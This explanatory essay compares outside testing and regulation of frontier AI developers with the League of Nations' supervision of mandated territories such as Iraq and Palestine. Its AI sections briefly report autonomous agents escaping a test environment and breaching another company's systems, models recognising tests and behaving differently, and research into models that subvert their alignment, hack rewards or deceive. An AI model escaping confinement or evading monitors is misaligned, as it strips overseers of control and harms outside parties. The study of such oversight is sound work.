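Until recently, most outside testers of AI models received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in better access, but its reasons are sound.

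In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

The outside inquiry that followed was narrow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe it as the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. This resembles the inquiry into one specific point that Lugard was willing to consider in 1925, except that he wanted the Council to choose the investigators.

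In September 2026 the leaders of several developers called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access inside a company similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access should let them watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to staff. The Commission's members had no comparable access.

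Anthropic gave such access to a six-person METR team in October. In November, OpenAI agreed to give it to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, with selected tests and records | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits |
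| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Public reports, which can explain the limits on the work |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory and one of those organisations, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

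Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). It can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can also run some of its own tests, but it needs OpenAI's permission for anything more. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since these people will handle valuable secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out an awkward evaluator.

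According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will ask whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

This kind of access can reveal faults that a company would probably not publicize. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents.

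### What evaluators may publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details could help malicious actors and others, such as information about training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see such material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works only if the evaluators can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

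Anthropic's terms with METR are fairly strong on this point. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes this power as narrow. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

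METR had less freedom earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public version. One advantage was that METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the review to be repeated periodically, whether or not a new model was due.

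OpenAI's terms with Transluce contain a more serious restriction. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. Its published results will cover only released models, which outsiders can already study to some extent. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee may well act on the findings, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it did.

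Transluce and Apollo Research have kept the right to describe the limits they worked under. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the refusals affected its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much a favourable report is worth. But the Commission had a similar freedom, and used it over the Palestine petition without getting better access. An evaluator's complaint about access will achieve little unless a regulator, the board or the public makes the company respond.

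### Who pays the evaluators

The League paid the Commission's members, so they did not depend on fees from the governments they questioned. AI evaluators have no equivalent source of money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Grants on this scale give an evaluator some independence from the companies it assesses but leave it dependent on its donors, and few organisations can raise so much.

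Under Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. It is hard to see how a firm that Anthropic pays can fully meet that standard.

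Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them home. The main regulator of national banks covers its costs by charging the banks fees, but it sets the fees itself, so a harsh report does not put its income at risk. AI developers could pay into a common fund on similar terms, which would be one way to provide the pooled money that Anthropic says it would prefer.

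### Levels of assurance

Embedded evaluators are new and have no agreed standard for how deep an assessment should go. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed one before the first teams started work inside companies. They define an audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit should also compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the plan.

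Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Level 1 is roughly the best practice of early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for the most capable AI in general. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or 4, partly because the technical methods do not exist.

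The Commission would have been near the bottom of this scale, because its wide scope did not make up for its thin access.

Brundage and colleagues also address out-of-date information, which had troubled the Commission too. Companies update their models and software constantly, so a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a serious incident or a new release.

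To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors. It also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The League had no waiting periods for its Commission, so Ormsby-Gore could sit on it and then return as Britain's representative.

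A company can also check itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe auditors who report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. These auditors could review the company's models, its decision-making, and the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring. Haiti's 1920 proposal relied on a similar idea, since a parliament can question officials without belonging to the administration. The parliament's report would have gone to the Council, but an internal auditor's findings normally stay inside the company.

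### Access, data and computing power

An auditor sometimes needs other resources more than greater access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor could use, measured by the size of the probe, the small neural network that carried out the audit. The auditor first saw only the model's final outputs, then also its probabilities, and finally its hidden layers, which perform the calculations between input and output. They trained a probe on each combination and measured how well it did.

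The first task was to measure fairness, meaning the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. Extra queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals did.

The second task is closest to the Commission's problem. The auditor questions a model, and its developer may report the real answer or substitute the model's answer to a different input. In tests on 1,500 small models, access was decisive. An auditor who sees only the reported answer has little to check it against, but one who sees the model's internal calculations can tell when the answer does not fit the question.

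The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, and more queries and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power still did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes bargain, for example with auditors accepting less access in exchange for more queries. That is plausible for fairness audits, but it would be a bad bargain if the worry is that the company may be misreporting what its model did. The results come from controlled experiments in which the researchers knew the right answers, and two of the three tasks used small models. Real auditors would also need logs, documents and conversations with staff, which the experiments did not measure.

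Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to an EconoTimes report citing TechCrunch. Some of today's methods may also become less effective. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Evaluators can now read much of a model's reasoning because many models reason in text. If developers adopt designs that reason internally, even an evaluator with an employee's access could have much less to read.

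### Government testing and the EU's power

The British and American government institutes also test models, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. A developer that disliked the results could decline to renew its agreement, although this might hurt it politically.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work, and can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses access faces the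 same fine as one that gives a misleading answer to an information request under Article 91.

The first of these makes insufficient information a reason to look for more, something the Commission did not achieve in 1925. There is no well-known case of the AI Office using this power so far.

The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, so its reach over a model used only inside a company is uncertain. Article 92 concerns access to the model, not to the people who built it, and it does not let the AI Office station staff inside a developer, whereas a draft bill in the US Congress would place government evaluators there.

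## What followed a criticism

When the Commission found fault with a government, it could only report this to the Council. The government itself answered, usually about a year later. Some AI regulators can fine a developer, and a few can keep a model off the market, though most of these powers are so new that officials have hardly used them.

### How a criticism travelled

One Council member, the rapporteur, summarised the Commission's report for the others and proposed a resolution. He usually came from a state without a mandate. According to the League of Nations study of 1945, the Council usually agreed with the Commission and asked the government to do what the Commission had requested. Sometimes the Council stressed one point or gave the Commission a new question to study. If the government had done nothing by the territory's next hearing, the Commission could raise the matter again,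 but neither it nor the Council could impose a penalty.

A complaint about the frontier between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi went through all these stages in about a year. When Britain and Belgium divided most of German East Africa in 1919, Britain kept Kissaka, a district in the east of the Rwandan kingdom, as a possible railway route. In 1922 the Commission told the Council that the frontier harmed the inhabitants' interests. The two governments negotiated and agreed to move the district to Belgian-run Ruanda-Urundi, and the Council recorded their agreement on 31 August 1923.

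Belgium was more willing than most governments to accept a criticism, because it gained land from this one. Pierre Orts, who had negotiated the 1919 frontier for Belgium, was now the Belgian member of the Commission. Britain had to give up land, and the Commission's opinion may have made that easier to justify in London. But neither government had to change how it ruled.

### Publicity

The Commission had no penalties to impose, so it relied mainly on publicity. Some governments disliked even a small amount of it. In 1922 the rules required the Commission to hold a public meeting before it sent its report to the Council. Sir James Allen of New Zealand asked the Council to drop this requirement and have the report sent directly to the Council with the government's comments attached. Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician representing South Africa, answered that the first public meeting had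 been a success and that the advantages on the whole outweighed the disadvantages. The Commission still held two public meetings the next year.

The printed minutes revealed far more than a public meeting could. They averaged over 200 pages a session, and the League sold them for five to twelve shillings (one to three dollars). At the Commission's suggestion, governments also sent them to their officials in the territories, so a district officer could read what its members thought of his work.

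States without a mandate or a Council seat could use this material in the League's Assembly. Each year, usually on Norway's proposal, the Assembly sent the mandates chapter of the League's annual report to a committee for full discussion. The Assembly then normally passed a resolution stressing some point or expressing a wish to the Council, the Commission or the mandatory powers.

Governments cared about what the League printed, as Herbst's 1923 plea against a censure showed. But Hofmeyr, the Administrator whom the members censured, kept his post.

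Publicity worked only if someone with influence over the government read the minutes and objected. British ministers had to face MPs like Benn, who quoted League documents to them, though even he did not change the government's mind about the list of questions. The people of the territories had the strongest reason to object, but most of them had no vote in the country that ruled them. Publishing in English and French also limited how many of them could read the League's documents.

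### The changes the League listed

Sean Lester, the League's acting secretary-general, wrote in 1945 that the mandates had worked "under the searchlight of public opinion". In the same League study, Anker wrote that the Commission's observations had often led to useful and important measures. He gave four examples, including the Kissaka frontier, and said he could have quoted many more.

In 1924 the Commission hoped that Britain would spend more on health in Tanganyika, and in 1927 its members noted that the health budget had grown considerably. But the territory's trade was recovering from the war and its revenue was rising, so health spending might have grown without the Commission. Anker did not report whether health's share of the total budget rose, which would be a better test of the Commission's influence.

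The evidence is stronger for Nauru, where Chinese labourers dug phosphate for export. In 1929 the Commission's members noted with satisfaction that the administration had acted on their suggestions about the labourers' treatment. Here Anker describes the measures as a response to the Commission, not just as later events, although he does not say what they were.

His last example concerns a French decree in Togoland and the Cameroons. In 1934 the members warned that it might infringe the rule of equal trading rights for League members. France had repealed the decree by the following year. The timing suggests that the warning mattered, and the members had a specific text to object to, as they did with South Africa's railway law. But traders from other countries also had reason to complain, and their governments could press France directly.

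Anker chose these examples while working for the Mandates Section, and he shows only that changes followed criticisms. Showing that the criticisms caused the changes would require the governments' internal papers from the time. The Commission probably deserves most of the credit for Nauru and some for the decree. But all four changes were fairly easy to make, and none required a government to abandon a policy it cared about.

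### Palestine, 1929–39

Palestine was a harder test, because the Commission criticised a great power on a matter its cabinet was following closely. In August 1929 a dispute over the Wailing Wall led to attacks on Jews in several towns. In about a week 133 Jews and at least 116 Arabs died, many of the Arabs killed by British police and troops. Britain sent an inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Walter Shaw. It found that Arabs had begun the violence but had not planned it, and that the causes were their disappointed political hopes and fears about their economic future.

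The Commission held an extraordinary session on the violence in June 1930 and criticized Britain more severely than Shaw had. The members thought Britain had kept too few police and troops in place to protect the inhabitants. They also thought it had done too little to create the social and economic conditions that might have reconciled Arabs to the mandate, and they doubted Shaw's lenient view of the Arab leaders. The British government rejected the main criticisms in its printed comments.

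But Britain could also use part of what the Commission had written. Britain's representative, Drummond Shiels, had argued that his government owed equal obligations to Jews and Arabs and could meet both. The members agreed that the two obligations had equal weight and were "in no sense irreconcilable". That October the government published a white paper (a policy statement) proposing tighter control of Jewish immigration and land purchases. It quoted the Commission's words there and welcomed the authority that the Council's approval had given them.

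Britain reformed the Palestine police, but it had brought in the head of Ceylon's police to advise on the reform before the Commission met. In February 1931 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, withdrew much of the white paper's policy in a letter to the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann. He was responding mainly to protests from Zionists and in Parliament, not to anything the Commission had written.

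In 1937 a British royal commission under Lord Peel called Britain's two obligations in Palestine contradictory and proposed dividing the country. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission replied that the mandate had become almost unworkable once Britain had publicly declared it so. This made the Commission's own supervision almost unworkable too, since it could hardly hold a government to terms that the government had said it could not carry out.

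Britain dropped partition and in May 1939 issued another white paper, which limited Jewish immigration to 75,000 people over five years, after which any more would need Arab consent. It also restricted land sales to Jews and promised an independent Palestine within ten years. The Commission considered this policy in June, with seven members present. Four could not say that it conformed to the mandate, because they thought the mandate's terms and the intentions behind them ruled out that conclusion. The other three thought that existing circumstances would justify the policy, provided the Council did not oppose it. All seven agreed that it departed from the interpretation of the mandate that the Commission, with Britain's agreement, had always held.

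Nationality probably explains part of the split. The three members willing to accept the policy included the French member and the British one, Lord Hankey, who had been secretary to the British cabinet until the year before. But Orts, whose country was also a mandatory power, sided with the majority.

The British government set out its disagreement in a letter of 5 August 1939. War began in September, before the Council could consider the dispute. Britain went ahead with its policy despite the members' verdict, which was their clearest against a major policy of a great power.

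### The governments on the Council

The Council would probably not have condemned the white paper even in peacetime. The Covenant required unanimity for most Council decisions, and Britain had a permanent seat. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice had advised that the Council should not count the votes of Britain and Turkey when it settled the frontier between Iraq and Turkey. Nobody established whether the same rule applied when the Council supervised a mandate.

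The question rarely mattered in practice, because rapporteurs generally proposed resolutions that the government concerned could accept. This kept relations polite, but it also let the government influence the wording of a criticism before the Council adopted it.

Mandatory powers also had reason to protect one another. If the Council had imposed a new duty on France in Syria, Britain would soon have had to accept it in Palestine. Chamberlain and Briand were defending this shared interest when they both attacked the Commission's proposals in September 1926. Council members without mandates had less at stake, but they needed Britain and France for their own security and had little to gain from a quarrel over a distant territory.

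A member state could bypass the Council and take a complaint to the Permanent Court, as Greece did over Palestine. Before the war the Ottoman authorities had granted public works concessions in Jerusalem to a Greek citizen, Mavrommatis. Britain later gave a competing concession to another businessman, Pinhas Rutenberg. In 1925 the court held that Britain had for a time breached its international obligations by giving Rutenberg the right to have the earlier concessions cancelled. It awarded no compensation because Mavrommatis had not proved a loss. Greece was protecting one of its own citizens, but the inhabitants of a mandated territory had no government that would do the same for them.

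### Could the League take a mandate away?

Smuts proposed in 1918 that the League should be able to remove a mandate after serious and prolonged abuse and give the territory to another state. The drafters of Article 22 left this power out but did not explicitly prohibit it. Some lawyers argued that anyone who grants a mandate can withdraw it, as a client can dismiss an agent. But the Allied powers had chosen the mandatory powers before the League approved the terms, and Japan relied on this when it kept its mandated islands after leaving the League. The Council never tried to withdraw a mandate, so the question was not settled during the League's existence.

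Even with a clear legal right to remove a state from its mandate, the League would have needed another state willing to take over and a way to make the first one leave. Removing France from Syria in 1926 would have meant finding a government prepared to take on a revolt, and removing Japan from its islands could have meant war. The Council therefore had no realistic option between a polite request and removal, which no member wanted.

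### Penalties in AI law

The EU comes closest to filling that gap for AI developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties or, after an evaluation has raised serious concern, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these steps requests, but a company that ignores one risks the same fine as for a misleading answer, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a large developer. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market yet.

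California's SB 53 has much smaller fines. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The law does not give any official the power to stop a release.

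New York's RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions down before the law took its final form, so New York officials will not be able to block a model either.

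The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The attorney general does not appear to have sued. Fining companies for breaking their own rules is an improvement on the League, which could only remind a government of its promises. But a company can write its own framework loosely, which makes a violation harder to prove.

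### How Washington has delayed releases

The US government has already delayed a model's release, though no law set out when it could do so. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said this formalised government approval for the public release of the most capable models.

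OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but the Center for American Progress pointed out that the company had seen the government make unprecedented use of export controls against Anthropic. The League's Council made polite requests with no such threat behind them. A White House body called the SI Force has also told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

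This pressure gets results quickly. But without a legal standard, a company cannot know in advance what it must show, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason. The Commission, by contrast, published its reasons at length but could do nothing if a government ignored them.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give federal officials the legal power to stop an AI release. All three would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place is a change from July, when Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described uniform national standards as one of the aims of the original FRONTIER Act.

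| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a release requires | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
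| Power to stop a release | The government could block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

In practice, the proposals differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, a developer would have to wait for approval. FRONTIER would let it go ahead unless the government intervened. The League's system worked like FRONTIER in this respect, and a government could carry on with a disputed policy while the Commission and the Council discussed it.

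The FRONTIER Act still goes well beyond publicity. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July version, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's training or deployment. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe up to $365 million, which gives it a much better reason to fix the problem than a single fine would.

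The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also give verification organisations, which would need a federal licence, a strong reason to put their criticism in writing. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to act. The Commission's members had no comparable reason, and sometimes softened their criticism to help the government they were supervising.

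The test is loose, however. Protection would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, so an optimistic developer could easily argue that its model passes.

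Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE AI the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, so the bill would cover systems that outsiders never see. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, also lists civil penalties.

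All three proposals would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Unlike the mandatory powers, which could vote on the Council, AI companies would not vote on decisions about themselves. But a Commerce Secretary who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China might hesitate to stop an American model, especially if the government was already using it. Clear published standards would make that hesitation easier to see, which is an argument for SAFE AI's approach over FRONTIER's.

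None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although Democrats will have more power in the next one. If SAFE AI passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

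## How territories and AI models leave supervision

The Commission could question a government only while a territory was under mandate. The League itself ended one mandate, Iraq's, in 1932. After the Second World War, South Africa claimed that its mandate over South West Africa had lapsed because the League no longer existed. In both cases, the supervised government had a large say in whether supervision would continue. An AI developer can also influence which rules apply to a model by keeping it inside the company.

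### Britain's proposal for Iraq

Under Article 22 of the Covenant, the former Ottoman territories would receive advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". The Covenant did not say who would judge this or on what evidence. According to the League of Nations study of 1945, Britain had promised King Faisal in their treaty of 1922 that it would try to get Iraq into the League as soon as possible. On 30 June 1930 the two governments signed a treaty of alliance that would take effect once Iraq joined and would let Britain keep air bases there. Britain could therefore stop reporting to Geneva and keep much of its military position.

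The Council wanted general rules before it decided on Iraq, and the Commission drew them up in June 1931. A territory leaving a mandate needed:

- a settled government and an administration able to keep essential services running;
- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout the territory;
- enough money for the normal needs of government;
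- laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to all.

The new state also had to give guarantees, including protection for minorities, freedom of worship, and respect for debts and rights that dated from the mandate. On 4 September 1931 the Council took note of these rules and asked the Commission whether Iraq met them. In early November the Commission's members questioned Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner in Iraq, at six meetings over three days.

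In a special report included in its minutes, the Permanent Mandates Commission considered a people's readiness to stand alone "above all a question of fact". Its members wanted to know whether Iraq had the institutions of a modern state, and whether its social conditions and civic spirit would make those institutions work. They acknowledged that they had never been able to observe any of this at first hand. They had Britain's annual reports, a special British report on Iraq's progress since 1920, the answers of Britain's representatives, and petitions with Britain's comments.

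The Permanent Mandates Commission accepted that Iraq had a working administration because the Commission had "no information which would justify a contrary opinion". For the same reason, it accepted Humphrys's judgment that the army and police could keep order. It found that Iraq could not defend itself against a foreign aggressor with its own forces, but counted the defence condition as met because Iraq would have the British alliance and the League's guarantees once it joined the League. It thought Iraq's current finances were healthy, but would not judge the soundness of a financial system whose currency was not yet in circulation.

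The lack of contrary information meant little, because the government proposing to end the mandate had supplied most of what the Commission knew. The members seem to have understood this, because they put great weight on a British promise. Humphrys had told them in June that if Iraq proved unworthy of their confidence, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The Commission wrote that without this declaration it could not have contemplated ending the mandate. But the declaration did not commit Britain to any particular action, and it gave nobody the right to demand one.

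### The members' doubts about minorities

Count de Penha Garcia, the Commission's Portuguese member, noted that minorities made up a quarter of Iraq's population. The Commission worried most about the Assyrians, a Christian people. Many had fled mountains that now belonged to Turkey, and about 1,800 served in forces that Britain paid.

On 3 November Orts asked whether the Assyrian patriarch had given the high commissioner a list of seventy-nine unpunished murders of Christians. Humphrys confirmed this but said the latest case on the list dated from 1926. He blamed bandits from across the frontier for nine out of ten such murders. When Orts asked why all the minorities feared the end of British control, Humphrys said their reasons were material, since most of the Assyrian soldiers, for example, would lose well-paid jobs.

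Humphrys proposed that Iraq sign a declaration protecting its minorities, like the one Albania had given the League. Lugard objected that the Albanian text relied on a member of the Council to report a breach, and that few members would take an interest in a country as distant as Iraq. He wanted the League to accept petitions from anyone on a minority's behalf, because people inside Iraq might be afraid of seeming disloyal.

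Rappard doubted that petitions would be enough. The procedure had produced uncertain results even in Europe, and he thought it better to have no written guarantees than to give petitioners false hope. He wanted the League to have a responsible representative on the spot. Palacios supported him, and Ruppel, the German member, suggested a special court of two British magistrates and one Iraqi, with a right of appeal to the Council.

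Humphrys replied that his government had the most serious objections to a League representative. He said that the British ambassador and the foreign consuls could speak up if anything went wrong, and that a show of distrust might turn Arabs against the minorities.

The members of the Permanent Mandates Commission already had one test of how Iraq treated a minority. In March 1929 the Council had asked for redress for the Bahá'ís, who had lost their sacred houses in Baghdad through a denial of justice. According to the minutes, Orts established on 2 November that nothing had happened, and concluded that the Iraqi government was not strong enough to make a majority respect a minority's rights. Humphrys answered that this was the only case in eleven years in which Britain had questioned the justice of an Iraqi court's decision. The case was still a poor sign, because if Iraq would not carry out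 a Council request while it was seeking League membership, it would have even less reason to do so as a member.

The Commission recommended a declaration on minorities and the petition rules that Lugard wanted. It mentioned the other ideas in its report only as "various suggestions", with a reference to the minutes. To protect foreigners living in Iraq, it recommended that Iraq keep foreign judges in its courts, which Humphrys believed Iraq would accept for another ten years. Foreigners would therefore be able to turn to a judge in Baghdad, while minorities would have to send petitions to Geneva.

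The Council settled the terms of Iraq's declaration on 19 May 1932. Iraq signed it and joined the League on 3 October, which ended the mandate automatically.

### The killings of 1933

The Assyrians had sent petitions before the mandate ended, but the Commission did not examine them until November 1932, and only because the Council asked it to. It recommended that Iraq settle the Assyrians together on the land. Iraq's representative said there was not enough land for this, and Britain agreed. A Council committee began looking for another solution. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-Fourth Session* (1933) record that Orts, who represented the Commission, refused to help because his task was to defend its recommendation. In December the Council took note of an Iraqi scheme for the Assyrians who still had no land.

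In July 1933 several hundred armed Assyrians crossed into Syria, hoping to settle there. When they returned in early August they fought Iraqi troops at the frontier, and the army then attacked Assyrian civilians in the north. On 11 August soldiers killed about 300 people at the village of Simele, where many Assyrians had gathered for protection. British officials estimated that about 600 Assyrians died in all, while Assyrian estimates run into the thousands. Bakr Sidqi, the army's commander in the north, was promoted.

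The Commission met in October to examine Britain's last report on Iraq, which covered events only up to the day the mandate ended. Some members doubted that they could mention the killings. Palacios said that one had to be alive to make a will, and that the Commission had ceased to exist for Iraq a year earlier. Orts thought it would be strange to pretend not to know about them, and argued that Britain's moral responsibility had outlived the mandate.

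Captain Vyvyan Holt, from the British embassy in Baghdad, represented Britain. When Orts invited him to speak about the Assyrians, he replied that the question was before the Council and offered to talk to members privately, and nobody pressed him further. Rappard told him that the members' hopes had been disappointed and their fears confirmed. The Commission's observations to the Council did not mention the Assyrians.

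The members also asked about the Bahá'ís for the last time. Rappard said that Iraq had incurred a moral debt under the mandate and that the Commission had lost the right to collect it. Holt replied that the duty of collecting it had passed to another body, but Rappard pointed out a few days later that no international body was still considering the case.

The League Council appointed a committee to deal with the Assyrians' future. The committee looked for land for them in Brazil and British Guiana without success, and several thousand eventually settled in Syria, which was still under mandate. The League had accepted Iraq's promises to protect its minorities, but in effect it tried to protect the Assyrians by helping them leave.

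A League representative in Iraq could have warned Geneva during the tense months before August and reported what the army had done, without depending on the Iraqi or British government for the facts. He might not have prevented the killings, which happened even though British diplomats were in the country and Britain still had its air bases there.

### South Africa's claims to South West Africa

Britain asked the League to end a mandate so that a territory could become independent, but South Africa hoped to absorb South West Africa. The terms of the mandate encouraged this by letting South Africa govern the territory as an integral part of its own. In the 1920s South Africa claimed full ownership of the territory's railways and used the word "sovereignty" to describe its position there. The Commission reported that the word was ambiguous. The Council then unanimously took the view that a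 mandatory power did not have sovereignty in the traditional sense, as the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard (1930)).

On 9 April 1946, as the League prepared to dissolve itself, South Africa told its Assembly that it would seek international recognition of South West Africa as part of South Africa. Until then it would carry out the mandate, and it regarded the end of the League as "in no way diminishing its obligations". Nine days later, the Assembly recognised that the League's functions over the mandates were ending. It noted that the governments administering the mandates intended to keep to their terms until they had agreed other arrangements with the United Nations, but it did not assign supervision to anyone.

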